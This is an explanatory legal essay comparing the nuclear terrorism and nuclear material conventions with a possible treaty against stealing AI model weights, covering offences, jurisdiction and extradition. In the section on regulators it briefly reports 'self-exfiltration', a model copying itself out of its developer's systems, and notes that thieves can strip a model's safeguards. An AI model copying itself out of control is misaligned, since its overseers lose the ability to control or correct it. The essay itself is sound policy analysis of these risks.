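# Nuclear terrorism conventions as models for criminalizing the theft or misuse of AI weights

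## What are the nuclear terrorism conventions, and why compare AI weights with nuclear material?

Two treaties require states to criminalize nuclear terrorism and the theft of nuclear material. The 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (the Nuclear Terrorism Convention) covers people who possess or use radioactive material, or damage nuclear facilities, to do serious harm. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a generation older and deals mainly with guarding such material and punishing those who steal it. States widened it through a 2005 Amendment, which came into force on 8 May 2016, and the treaty as amended is the Amended Physical Protection Convention. Each treaty binds only its states parties, the states that have formally accepted it, which usually takes more than a signature.

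The two treaties are relevant to AI because they could serve as a legal model for addressing a newer concern. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, consists largely of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. States might agree to make it a crime everywhere to steal those weights or to use AI to build weapons, much as they did for nuclear material. Whether that would work depends first on what the nuclear treaties do.

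### How a suppression convention works

Both are suppression conventions, in which states promise to make an act a crime in their own law and to prosecute or extradite those accused of it. The pattern comes from aviation. There were 87 hijackings in 1969, more than in all the years from 1930 to 1967, according to the Commonwealth. In December 1970 a conference at The Hague adopted a convention that required each state party to make hijacking a crime in its own law. A state that found a hijacker on its territory had to extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors, and the convention created no international court.

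Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute, and they call the 1970 wording the "Hague formula". According to *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), a report from the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body on international law, about three-quarters of the later treaties with such a duty follow that formula. The Commission also identified supporting duties. A state must make the offence a crime in its own law. It must give its courts jurisdiction when it has a link to the crime, and also when the suspect is merely present in its territory and it does not extradite them. It must also secure custody of the suspect, make a preliminary inquiry, and treat the offence as extraditable.

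In 2012 the International Court of Justice explained how these parts fit together, in a case that Belgium brought against Senegal under the convention against torture, which uses the same formula. A state must submit the case to prosecutors whether or not another state has asked for the suspect. Extradition is optional, but submitting the case is an obligation, and a state that neglects it violates international law. Prosecutors may still decide, on the evidence, not to bring charges, so the formula guarantees only that a competent authority will consider the case.

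The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has nearly all of these provisions. Its text, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2005), requires states to make the offences national crimes with penalties that match their gravity (Article 5), sets out rules on jurisdiction (Article 9), and requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects (Article 11). Suppose a citizen of one state party acquires radioactive material in a second, intending to kill people with it, and the police find him in a third. The third state may extradite him to either of the others. If it doesn't, its own prosecutors must take up the case, even though he did nothing on its soil.

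The treaties also work without defining terrorism. States have disagreed over a definition for decades. In 1998, a few months after the bombings in Dar es Salaam and Nairobi, Tanzania's delegate told a United Nations committee that "we cannot keep running away" from it. The suppression conventions avoid the problem by describing particular acts. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *The International Legal Framework against Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) points out that only some of their offences require a terrorist motive, such as coercing a government. A treaty on AI could do the same. Its drafters would still have the hard task of describing the act of taking weights, but they could leave out the thief's political motives.

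The method had become routine by 2019, when the United Nations' *International Instruments related to the Prevention and Suppression of International Terrorism* reprinted 19 universal instruments, including the 1970 hijacking convention and the nuclear treaties.

### Where the two nuclear treaties came from

The physical protection convention came first. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*, states adopted it on 26 October 1979, it opened for signature on 3 March 1980, and it entered into force on 8 February 1987. Some writers therefore date it to 1979 and others to 1980. From the start, its parties had to make the theft of nuclear material a crime. Their duties to guard the material were much narrower. They covered only civilian material in international transport, so they did not apply to reactors or to uranium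 that stayed within one country.

The July 2005 Amendment closed most of that gap. It extended the protection duties to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and added smuggling and sabotage to the list of offences, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Amendment took effect almost eleven years later, once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it.

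The Nuclear Terrorism Convention began as a draft of 20 articles that Russia presented in February 1998 to a committee the UN General Assembly had set up to write treaties against terrorism. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee Begins Considering Draft Convention to Suppress Nuclear Terrorism Acts* (1998), a press release on the debate, reports Russia's argument that the escape of nuclear components from state control could not be ruled out, and that the 1980 convention did not cover material held for military purposes. Brazil doubted that the world needed another treaty. The Netherlands would have preferred a protocol to the 1980 convention, perhaps negotiated in Vienna, where the IAEA is based. Finland observed that one clause of the draft, read literally, made every use of nuclear material a crime. France conceded that nuclear terrorism did not look like a major threat at the time, but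 supported a treaty because the consequences would be so grave.

France's reasoning is the closest parallel in this history to the AI debate. The hijacking convention followed a wave of hijackings, but states drafted the nuclear terrorism convention knowing that the catastrophe it addressed had not happened. In November 1998 Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, called the draft the first anti-terrorist treaty designed as a "pre-emptive instrument", and the committee's Canadian chairman, Philippe Kirsch, described it similarly, according to the United Nations' *Opening Debate on Draft Convention for Suppression of Nuclear Terrorism* (1998). The precedent is a little weaker than this suggests, because Lavrov also insisted that the threat was not hypothetical and that states had met such cases more than once. In addition, by the time the text was ready, the attacks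 of 11 September 2001 had made any treaty against terrorism easier to defend.

The committee was also slow to agree on a text, doing so only on 1 April 2005. In that same debate, the Non-Aligned Movement objected to the article on armed forces, among others. Australia's delegate said the committee reached consensus only when Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States withdrew their amendments (United Nations, *Ad Hoc Committee Adopts Draft Nuclear Terrorism Convention*, 2005). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the General Assembly adopted the convention on 13 April 2005, and it entered into force on 7 July 2007, after the twenty-second ratification.

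### What weights are, and why a stolen copy matters

An automated training process sets a model's weights, which together determine how the model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that there are hundreds of billions to trillions of them. After training, they are stored in what is effectively a single computer file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes obtaining that file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. The research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says more cautiously that in some but not all cases, the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. RAND's caution seems right, because a frontier model runs on large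 numbers of specialised chips, and a thief without them could do little with the file.

For a thief who does have them, the theft changes who controls the model. Ordinary users reach a closed model through its developer's servers. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who the customer is and cut off an account that someone abuses. These safeguards depend on the developer standing between the user and the weights. An adversary who has the weights doesn't need an account, so the developer can't cut off access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that such an adversary can also strip out the safeguards, strengthen the model in harmful fields and put it to new purposes.

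Stolen weights also can't be reliably recovered. Unlike recovering a stolen canister of uranium, seizing a hard drive of stolen weights may leave the thief with other copies, and police may never learn how many exist. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe weights that have become public as "irreversibly proliferated". A thief may have every reason to keep the file secret, so theft does not always lead to publication, but when it does, a later arrest does not reverse it.

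Regulators have begun to treat weights accordingly. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models in its highest-risk class to protect them from theft, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) traces that duty to the worry that losing control of a model weakens the safeguards against misuse. The Act's code of practice also covers "self-exfiltration", where a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. A suppression convention has no obvious way to address that risk, because it depends on there being a human suspect. In the United States, a framework of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), and in June 2026 the government applied licence requirements to individual models.

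### The argument from a shared interest

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the nuclear comparison at length. They argue that if one great power tried to dominate its rivals through AI, it would frighten them into sabotaging its project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by strikes on its data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

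Deterrence of this kind influences the intentions of governments that have something to lose. Terrorist groups and small pariah states, which the paper calls "rogue actors", are less predictable, so its second step is to limit what they can do. Rival states share an interest in this. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, because neither country gains if a third party gets some. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States started the Nunn–Lugar programme to help contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and his co-authors think Washington and Beijing could find the same common ground on AI.

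The history of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention supports them on this point, perhaps better than their own examples do, since Russia proposed that treaty and the United States dropped its amendments so that it could be adopted. But the argument shows only that rivals share an interest, not that a criminal-law treaty is the way to serve it. The precedents it relies on here, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nunn–Lugar, work by other means.

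A further difficulty is that the paper proposes to treat AI chips like enriched uranium, because both are physical objects that officials can count and trace. It discusses weights separately, under information security, and compares them with weapon designs and recipes for pathogens. The only international agreement it suggests for weights is a ban on releasing those of any model as capable as an expert virologist. That ban would apply to developers who publish their own weights, so it would cover different people from a treaty against theft.

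Hendrycks and colleagues are also relaxed about theft by governments. They think security that could keep out a superpower is implausible, and they include "model weights stolen" on their ladder of measures that rival states might take against each other's projects. They worry more about public release, which would put the model in terrorists' hands. *Certified Safe* instead treats a foreign state's theft of an American frontier model as the most worrying case. A treaty against rogue actors would address the larger danger if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, but if *Certified Safe* is right, it would miss the most important thieves, foreign states with the chips to run a stolen model.

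### Where the comparison breaks down

Weights differ from nuclear material in at least five respects that a drafter would have to face:

- A thief can copy weights exactly and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock.
- Weights are not scarce. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, while the developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download.
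- Weights give off no radiation. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention defines radioactive material partly by the radiation it emits, and the same property allows a detector to find it at a border. An encrypted file of weights looks like any other encrypted file.
- Private companies own most frontier weights. The Russian draft of 1998 would have sent recovered nuclear components back to the state that owned them or the state they came from.
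- Almost everyone has a lawful use for a capable model. Nuclear material has peaceful uses too, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention recognises every state's right to them, but few people ever need to hold any.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full draft of a convention against the theft of AI weights. Related drafts have other aims. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft by the institute, a research group that wants development halted, with fifteen articles against building superintelligence, the first modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Notes on that draft in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* suggest extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. This would make individuals criminally liable for building a system, but not for stealing one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would limit the computing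 power that goes into any model. A drafter looking for the wording of a theft offence has to go back to the nuclear texts.

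## Which acts do the two conventions make crimes?

Only the Amended Physical Protection Convention makes the theft of nuclear material a crime in itself. Under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, someone who quietly takes plutonium commits a crime only if he means to do harm or knowingly helps someone who does. Anyone drafting an offence for stolen weights would have to choose between these two approaches or combine them. Each treaty defines its main terms in Article 1 and lists its crimes in a single article, Article 2 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention and Article 7 of the Amended Physical Protection Convention.

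### Possession, use and threats

Three definitions in the first article of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, whose full text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014), set the scope of its offences. "Radioactive material" means nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and any other substance whose atoms break down spontaneously and give off ionizing radiation, if it could kill, seriously injure, or do substantial damage to property or the environment. The definition covers the caesium and cobalt sources that hospitals and factories use. It presumably excludes the tiny amount of americium in a smoke detector, although the text gives no numerical threshold.

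A "device" is either a nuclear explosive or anything that scatters radioactive material or emits radiation and could do the same kinds of harm. This includes a dirty bomb, which is an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. A "nuclear facility" is any reactor, including one that drives a ship or a spacecraft, or any plant or vehicle being used to produce, store, process or transport radioactive material, so a lorry counts while it is carrying a radioactive source.

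The main offences in Article 2 apply to a person who acts "unlawfully and intentionally". According to *Criminalization Requirements and Other Relevant Provisions* (2022), a leaflet from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), an act is unlawful if it has no legitimate justification and intentional if it is deliberate. A hospital physicist who looks after a caesium source acts intentionally but not unlawfully. The leaflet also lists a third requirement, specific intent, which means the result the person wants to bring about.

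Article 2(1)(a) makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a device, with the intent to cause death, serious bodily injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. The offence requires no further act, so a man who keeps caesium in his garage and plans to put it into an office ventilation system has already committed it.

Article 2(1)(b) makes it a crime to use radioactive material or a device in any way, or to use or damage a nuclear facility in a way that releases or risks releasing radioactive material. The aims that count for possession also count here, as does the aim of forcing a person, an international organization or a state to do something or refrain from it. The possession clause does not include this last aim, so a blackmailer who acquires a source purely as leverage, and never intends to release it, does not commit the possession offence.

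A person who threatens any of the acts of use commits a separate crime under Article 2(2)(a) as soon as he makes the threat, if the circumstances make it credible. Even a bluff could count, because the clause does not mention whether the person could carry out the threat. The White House's *International Convention for Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), which passed the State Department's analysis of the treaty to the Senate, described the threat offence as new. The 1980 physical protection convention had already made it a crime to threaten to kill with nuclear material, but the offence may have been new compared with the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings and the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which the analysis used as its precedents.

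Article 2(2)(b) makes it a crime to demand radioactive material, a device or a facility by credible threat or by force. The UNODC leaflet describes specific intent as a general requirement, but its own table lists none for demands, and neither does the treaty. A gang that holds up a lorry at gunpoint and demands its radioactive cargo is therefore guilty even if it only wants to sell the cargo, whereas an employee who secretly takes the same material to sell is not.

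The treaty also makes it an offence to attempt a crime of possession or use, to be an accomplice to any of the crimes described so far, or to organize or direct others to commit them. The broadest clause, Article 2(4)(c), covers anyone who intentionally contributes in any other way to such a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. A supplier who only wants the group's money is therefore guilty if he knows what it intends to do.

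Article 7(1)(a) requires states to take practicable measures against preparations for these crimes, including measures to prohibit the illegal activities of people who "knowingly provide technical assistance or information". This preventive duty does not add to the crimes listed in Article 2. The duty to extradite or prosecute applies only to those crimes, so it covers someone who sells the design of a device only if he also meets the test for an accomplice or a contributor. Otherwise, national law determines whether the sale is a crime.

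According to the State Department's analysis, a few delegations tried to add the dumping of radioactive waste to the list, but the United States and other nuclear powers resisted, arguing that dumping belonged in environmental treaties. A company that dumps waste into a river to save money therefore commits no offence under Article 2, however much damage it does. The required aims also meet Finland's objection that the Russian draft was too broad.

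### Theft, smuggling and sabotage

Article 7 of the Amended Physical Protection Convention has eleven clauses, (a) to (k). Its opening words, "The intentional commission of", apply to all of them, but only some of the clauses mention harm. The amended text is in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019).

Clause (a) covers dangerous handling. It makes it a crime to receive, possess, use, transfer, alter, dispose of or disperse nuclear material without lawful authority, if the act causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. The person's aim is irrelevant, so someone who keeps plutonium powder in an open jar in a block of flats could be guilty even if they mean no harm.

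It is less clear whether he would have to know about the danger. "Intentional" might apply only to the handling, or also to the harm. The later clause on sabotage requires an offender either to cause the harm intentionally or to know that it is likely, and clause (a) has no such wording. That suggests intentional handling is enough, but a national parliament could reasonably require knowledge of the danger in its own law.

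Clauses (b) and (c) contain the property crimes, which are theft or robbery of nuclear material and embezzlement or fraudulent obtaining of it. Neither clause mentions harm, motive or a minimum quantity. The treaty doesn't define theft or embezzlement, so each state can rely on the meaning its courts already use. The four terms cover an outsider who breaks in, a robber who uses force, an employee who keeps material his employer entrusted to him, and a buyer who gets a delivery with a forged licence.

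All of this was in the original treaty, printed in the IAEA's *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008) counts four new offences in the 2005 Amendment:

- smuggling, which means moving nuclear material into or out of a state without lawful authority
- sabotage of a nuclear facility
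- organizing or directing others to commit one of the crimes
- contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose, on nearly the same terms as in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

The smuggling clause doesn't require the material to be stolen, so even a rightful owner who ships uranium abroad without permission commits the offence. The Amendment also added environmental damage to the harms that count, and extended the offence of attempt to cover smuggling and sabotage.

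States must guard against a wider range of acts than they must make crimes. Article 1 defines the sabotage they must guard against as any deliberate act against a facility or material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation, even indirectly. Clause (e) of Article 7, which doesn't use the word "sabotage", makes it a crime to act against a facility or interfere with its operation only if the person intentionally causes death, serious injury or substantial damage through radiation, or knows that such harm is likely. A protester who cuts through a fence and disables a pump might meet the definition of sabotage without committing the crime. Clause (e) also exempts acts that comply with the national law of the state where the facility stands, which would presumably protect an operator who vents gas from a reactor under the regulator's rules.

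The remaining clauses make it an offence to demand nuclear material by threat, force or any other form of intimidation. They also cover threats to use nuclear material to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, and threats to sabotage a facility. A threat to steal nuclear material is an offence only if the person makes it to compel someone to do or not do something.

### Harmful purpose or theft as such

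The table compares the main offences in the two treaties. In the table, "serious harm" means death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment.

| Treaty and clause | Conduct | Object | Mental element | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention, 2(1)(a) | Possessing; making a device | Radioactive material or a device | Intent to cause serious harm | None |
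| 2(1)(b) | Using in any way | Radioactive material or a device | Intent to cause serious harm or to compel someone | None |
| 2(1)(b) | Using or damaging | Nuclear facility | Intent to cause serious harm or to compel someone | A release of radioactive material, or the risk of one |
| 2(2)(a) | Threatening an act of use under 2(1)(b) | Radioactive material, a device or a facility | No further purpose stated | None, but the threat must be credible |
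| 2(2)(b) | Demanding by threat or force | Radioactive material, a device or a facility | Intentional demand | None, but any threat must be credible |
| Amended Physical Protection Convention, 7(1)(a) | Handling without lawful authority | Nuclear material | Intentional act | Serious harm, actual or likely |
| 7(1)(b) and (c) | Theft, robbery, embezzlement, fraud | Nuclear material | Intentional act | None |
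| 7(1)(d), new in 2005 | Moving across a border without lawful authority | Nuclear material | Intentional act | None |
| 7(1)(e), new in 2005 | Attacking or interfering with operation | Nuclear facility | Intent to cause serious harm, or knowledge that it is likely | Serious harm through radiation, actual or likely |
| 7(1)(f) | Demanding by threat, force or intimidation | Nuclear material | Intentional demand | None |
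| 7(1)(g) | Threatening serious harm, sabotage or theft | Nuclear material or a facility | Intent to compel someone, if the threat is of theft | None |

The main contrast is between the possession and theft rows. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention makes possession a crime because of what the holder plans to do, while the Amended Physical Protection Convention makes theft a crime whatever the thief plans to do, because he had no right to the material.

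Each approach misses people the other would catch. A laboratory technician licensed to work with a caesium source might decide to poison a colleague with it. He has stolen nothing, and caesium is not nuclear material, so he commits no offence under the Amended Physical Protection Convention. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention very probably applies to him from the moment he forms the plan, since a research licence hardly justifies keeping the source to poison someone. His lawyer could still argue that his possession was not "unlawful", and the treaty does not settle the point.

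A theft offence is also much easier to prove than one that requires a harmful purpose. A prosecutor can usually prove theft by showing that the material is missing, that the accused had it, and that nobody allowed him to take it. Proving a harmful purpose requires messages, plans, purchases or a confession, and a careful offender may leave no such evidence until he is nearly ready to act. With a theft offence, the police can arrest him much earlier, without having to find out what he wanted.

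An offence that ignores purpose, such as theft, works only when it is already clear who may lawfully hold the material, so theft is not always the better template. For nuclear material this is mostly clear, because few people may hold any and they need a licence. Radioactive sources, however, are in thousands of hospitals, factories and building sites. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers all of them and relies on purpose to distinguish terrorists from lawful users such as radiographers.

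A thief who takes a caesium source from a hospital to sell the metal casing as scrap commits no offence under either treaty. The Amended Physical Protection Convention does not cover caesium, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires a harmful purpose, which he lacks. He may still kill people if he opens the source. National law can punish him, but neither treaty obliges another state to extradite or prosecute him if he flees.

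Many states have joined both treaties and can implement both with one law. UNODC (2023) offers model criminal provisions, drafted jointly with the IAEA, that cover the offences in both. A law that copied these provisions in full would still not cover the official activities of a state's military forces, which both treaties exclude.

### How much plutonium makes a crime?

Both treaties define nuclear material by isotope, that is, by which variants of an element it contains, and in nearly identical words. The definition covers four things:

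- plutonium, unless more than 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238
- uranium-233
- uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233
- natural uranium, once it is no longer in the form of ore or ore residue.

Anything that contains one of these also counts. The definition excludes plutonium-238, which engineers use as a heat source in spacecraft and which is a poor choice for a bomb, but it is still radioactive material under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention.

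"Enriched" has an exact meaning. Uranium is enriched when the following inequality holds, where each symbol stands for the number of atoms of that isotope:

(U-233 + U-235) ÷ U-238 > the natural ratio of U-235 to U-238

Natural uranium is about 0.72 per cent uranium-235 and 99.27 per cent uranium-238, a ratio of roughly 0.0073. A sample with 1 per cent uranium-235 has a ratio of about 0.0101, so it is enriched. Depleted uranium, the leftover from enrichment, has a ratio below the natural one. It is neither enriched nor natural, so it falls outside the definition.

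The definition mentions no quantities, but Annex II of the Amended Physical Protection Convention uses quantities to sort nuclear material into three categories. The figures below are for unirradiated material, which the annex treats as including anything that gives off no more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre without shielding.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
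|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |
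| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |

These categories determine how closely the material must be guarded during international transport. For storage along the way, Category III requires an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. Category I also requires the state to check that everyone with access is trustworthy, and guards to be in close contact with response forces. Amounts below Category III need only "prudent management practice". National regulators use the same thresholds. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeats them in *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of its rules on nuclear exports.

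States have more freedom over material inside their own borders. The Amendment requires them to protect civilian material, but a state can exempt some of it from its protection regime if it reasonably decides that the material doesn't need such protection. American officials told the Senate committee that Britain proposed this exemption in June 2002, with Belgium's support, because very small quantities posed little proliferation risk. The officials did not expect the United States to use it.

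Neither the categories nor the opt-out affects the crimes in Article 7. The opt-out applies only to the article on protection, and the theft clause sets no minimum quantity. A state that decides 5 grams of plutonium needs no special guard must still make stealing it a crime. The state can let the quantity influence the sentence, since the treaty requires only that penalties reflect the gravity of the offence and sets no minimum penalty.

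### An insider with five grams to sell

UNODC teaches the Nuclear Terrorism Convention through short fictional cases, each followed by questions and answers. The same method can show which acts each treaty makes a crime. Suppose a technician at a civilian fuel plant takes 5 grams of plutonium, one four-hundredth of the Category I threshold, and looks for a buyer. He wants to pay off his debts and has no plan to hurt anyone.

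Under the Amended Physical Protection Convention, someone who steals 5 grams of plutonium is guilty as soon as he takes it. If the plutonium was in his care, a court might call the crime embezzlement instead of theft, but the treaty covers both. If guards stop him at the gate, he has at least attempted the crime. If he drives the plutonium across a border, he is also guilty of smuggling. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that 5 grams could hurt anyone or that the thief knew what a buyer might do with it.

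A buyer who commissioned the theft commits an offence by organizing or directing it. A buyer who becomes involved only afterwards has received nuclear material without lawful authority, which is an offence under clause (a) only if his act causes serious harm or is likely to. The treaty has no separate crime of receiving stolen nuclear material. A dealer who buys the plutonium later, keeps it safely sealed and never takes it abroad may therefore commit no offence under Article 7, though the ordinary law on stolen goods would still apply.

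Under Article 2 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, however, the technician commits no offence. He deliberately possesses radioactive material without any right to it, but he doesn't intend death, injury or damage, and he has threatened nobody and used no force. He isn't guilty of attempted possession either, because an attempt requires the same intent.

That changes if a buyer tells him what the plutonium is for. Suppose three men say they want to contaminate a railway station, and he sells it to them anyway. They now possess radioactive material with intent to cause harm, and he has contributed to their crime knowing what they intend, which is enough even if his own motive is still money. If he only suspects their plan and deliberately doesn't ask, the case is much weaker, since the clause requires knowledge and does not mention recklessness.

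An undercover officer posing as the buyer would help prove the theft and the attempted sale, but not the missing element under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, because there would be no real group whose plan the technician could further.

If the technician had worked at a weapons laboratory and stolen the same 5 grams of plutonium for the same reason, his theft would not have been an offence under either treaty. The Amended Physical Protection Convention does not apply to material that a state uses or retains for military purposes. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention does cover military plutonium, but its offences require an intent that he lacks.

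## Where can an offender be tried, and when must a state extradite?

A technician who steals plutonium and leaves the country has committed a crime under the Amended Physical Protection Convention, but he can be convicted only if some court has the power to try him. Both nuclear treaties therefore give several states jurisdiction over the same act and set out how the duty to extradite or prosecute applies. The drafters had in mind people who carry objects across borders, so their rules fit a copied file less well.

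### Which states can try the suspect

Article 9 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, in the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed, separates the grounds of jurisdiction that a state must write into its law from those it may add. A state must be able to try an offence when:

- someone commits it on the state's territory
- someone commits it on a ship flying the state's flag or an aircraft on its register
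- the offender is one of its nationals, wherever he acted
- the suspect is on its territory and it does not extradite him to another state with jurisdiction.

The last ground matters most to a fugitive. Without it, a state with no other link to the crime could arrest him, but its courts would have to let him go. UNODC says the aim is to give as many states as possible the power to prosecute, so that no safe havens remain.

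A state may also claim jurisdiction when the victim is its national, when the target is its government building abroad, such as an embassy, or when the offender wanted to force that state to do something. Two rarer optional grounds cover stateless offenders who habitually live in the state and crimes aboard an aircraft that its government operates. A state that adopts any of these optional grounds must notify the UN Secretary-General when it joins.

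Article 8 of the Amended Physical Protection Convention, in the consolidated text that the US Department of Energy hosts, is shorter, with the same four mandatory grounds for jurisdiction but only one optional ground. That ground lets a state claim jurisdiction when it is the exporter or importer in an international shipment of nuclear material. The 2005 Amendment did not change these rules. Britain's *The Extradition (Protection of Nuclear Material) Order 1991* (1991) reprints the first three paragraphs of Article 8 in almost their current form.

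Article 8 does not mention the victim's nationality, but both treaties allow states to use any other jurisdiction their own law gives them. Neither treaty ranks competing claims, so if three states ask for the same suspect, the state holding him can choose among them.

Article 3 excludes purely domestic cases from most of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. Suppose a Canadian poisons his Canadian colleagues with caesium in Toronto and stays in Canada. If no other state has a basis for jurisdiction beyond the suspect's presence, the duty to extradite or prosecute does not apply, though Canada would presumably prosecute him anyway. If one of the colleagues is Brazilian, Brazil has an optional ground for jurisdiction, so the exclusion does not apply. Even in an excluded case, the articles on prevention, fair treatment and legal assistance still apply where appropriate.

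The Amended Physical Protection Convention has no comparable exclusion, though it excuses a state from reporting on criminal proceedings in some domestic cases. The difference would matter for AI, because a developer, its servers and a dishonest employee may all be in one country. A treaty on weights that copied Article 3 would not cover many insider thefts until the thief or the copy crossed a border.

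### From the first report to extradition

Under Article 10 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, a state that learns a suspect may be on its territory must investigate the facts it has received. The Amended Physical Protection Convention has no separate duty of this kind.

A 2024 judgment shows that the duty can have consequences. Ukraine had sued Russia under the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which contains a nearly identical clause. The International Court of Justice (2024) held, by thirteen votes to two, that Russia had violated the convention by failing to investigate alleged offenders about whom Ukraine had sent information. The Court rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention (American Society of International Law), which included claims under the articles on freezing funds, prosecuting offenders and giving legal assistance (Library of Congress, 2024). This suggests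 that it is easier to hold a state to account for ignoring a tip-off than for investigating and then declining to prosecute.

The state must then keep the suspect from leaving if the circumstances justify it. The Amended Physical Protection Convention expressly lists detention as one way to do this. Under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, the suspect may contact a representative of his own state and receive visits from one. The state holding him must immediately notify the other states that have established jurisdiction, promptly send them the findings of its investigation, and tell them whether it intends to try him itself.

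The duty to extradite or prosecute then applies "without exception whatsoever" and without undue delay, in the words of both treaties.

Extradition usually needs a legal basis, and no state has an extradition treaty with every other. The nuclear treaties add their offences to every existing extradition treaty between their parties, and the parties promise to include them in future ones. States that extradite without a treaty must treat the offences as extraditable. States that require a treaty may use the nuclear treaty itself as the legal basis, but they don't have to.

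India chose to treat the nuclear material convention as an extradition treaty with any other party. The government's order, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2010), relies on a section of the Indian Extradition Act that allows this. It came almost eight years after the convention took effect for India. Ireland's foreign minister made a similar order in 2019, the Irish Statute Book's *Extradition (Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material) Order 2019* (2019). A government that joins a treaty may therefore also have to activate the extradition clause in its own law.

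Another clause covers states that extradite only for crimes committed in the requesting state's territory. If a Kenyan steals uranium in France and flees to Peru, and Kenya requests his extradition, Peru must treat the theft as if it had also happened in Kenya.

The treaties also remove the political offence exception, which traditionally let a state refuse extradition because the crime was political. UNODC traces the exception to the nineteenth century and the idea that resistance to dictatorship deserved support. The original physical protection convention left the exception intact, and the 2005 Amendment removed it. Someone who attacks a reactor to bring down a government can no longer avoid extradition solely because the crime was political.

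A state may still refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request was made to punish someone for his race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion, or that extradition would prejudice his position for one of those reasons. Prosecution for a political crime will sometimes be hard to distinguish from punishment for a political opinion. But a state that refuses on this ground must still submit the case to its own prosecutors, so the refusal does not give the suspect immunity.

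### What the duty does not guarantee

The case of Hissène Habré shows how slowly a state can carry out its obligation. Habré was president of Chad from 1982 to 1990, and the International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal* holds his political police responsible for tens of thousands of deaths. He later lived in Senegal, where victims filed a complaint against him in 2000. The Dakar Court of Appeal ruled that it could not hear the case, because Senegal had joined the Convention against Torture without giving its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad. Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him in 2005. Senegal passed a law granting that jurisdiction in 2007 and received another complaint in 2008, but still had no proceedings under way in 2010.

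Belgium sued Senegal, and the judgment in *Questions Relating to the Obligation to Extradite or Prosecute* was the International Court of Justice's first on that duty, according to Andenas and Weatherall (2013). Senegal argued that it had changed its law and was preparing a trial, and that Belgium could not dictate how Senegal met its commitments.

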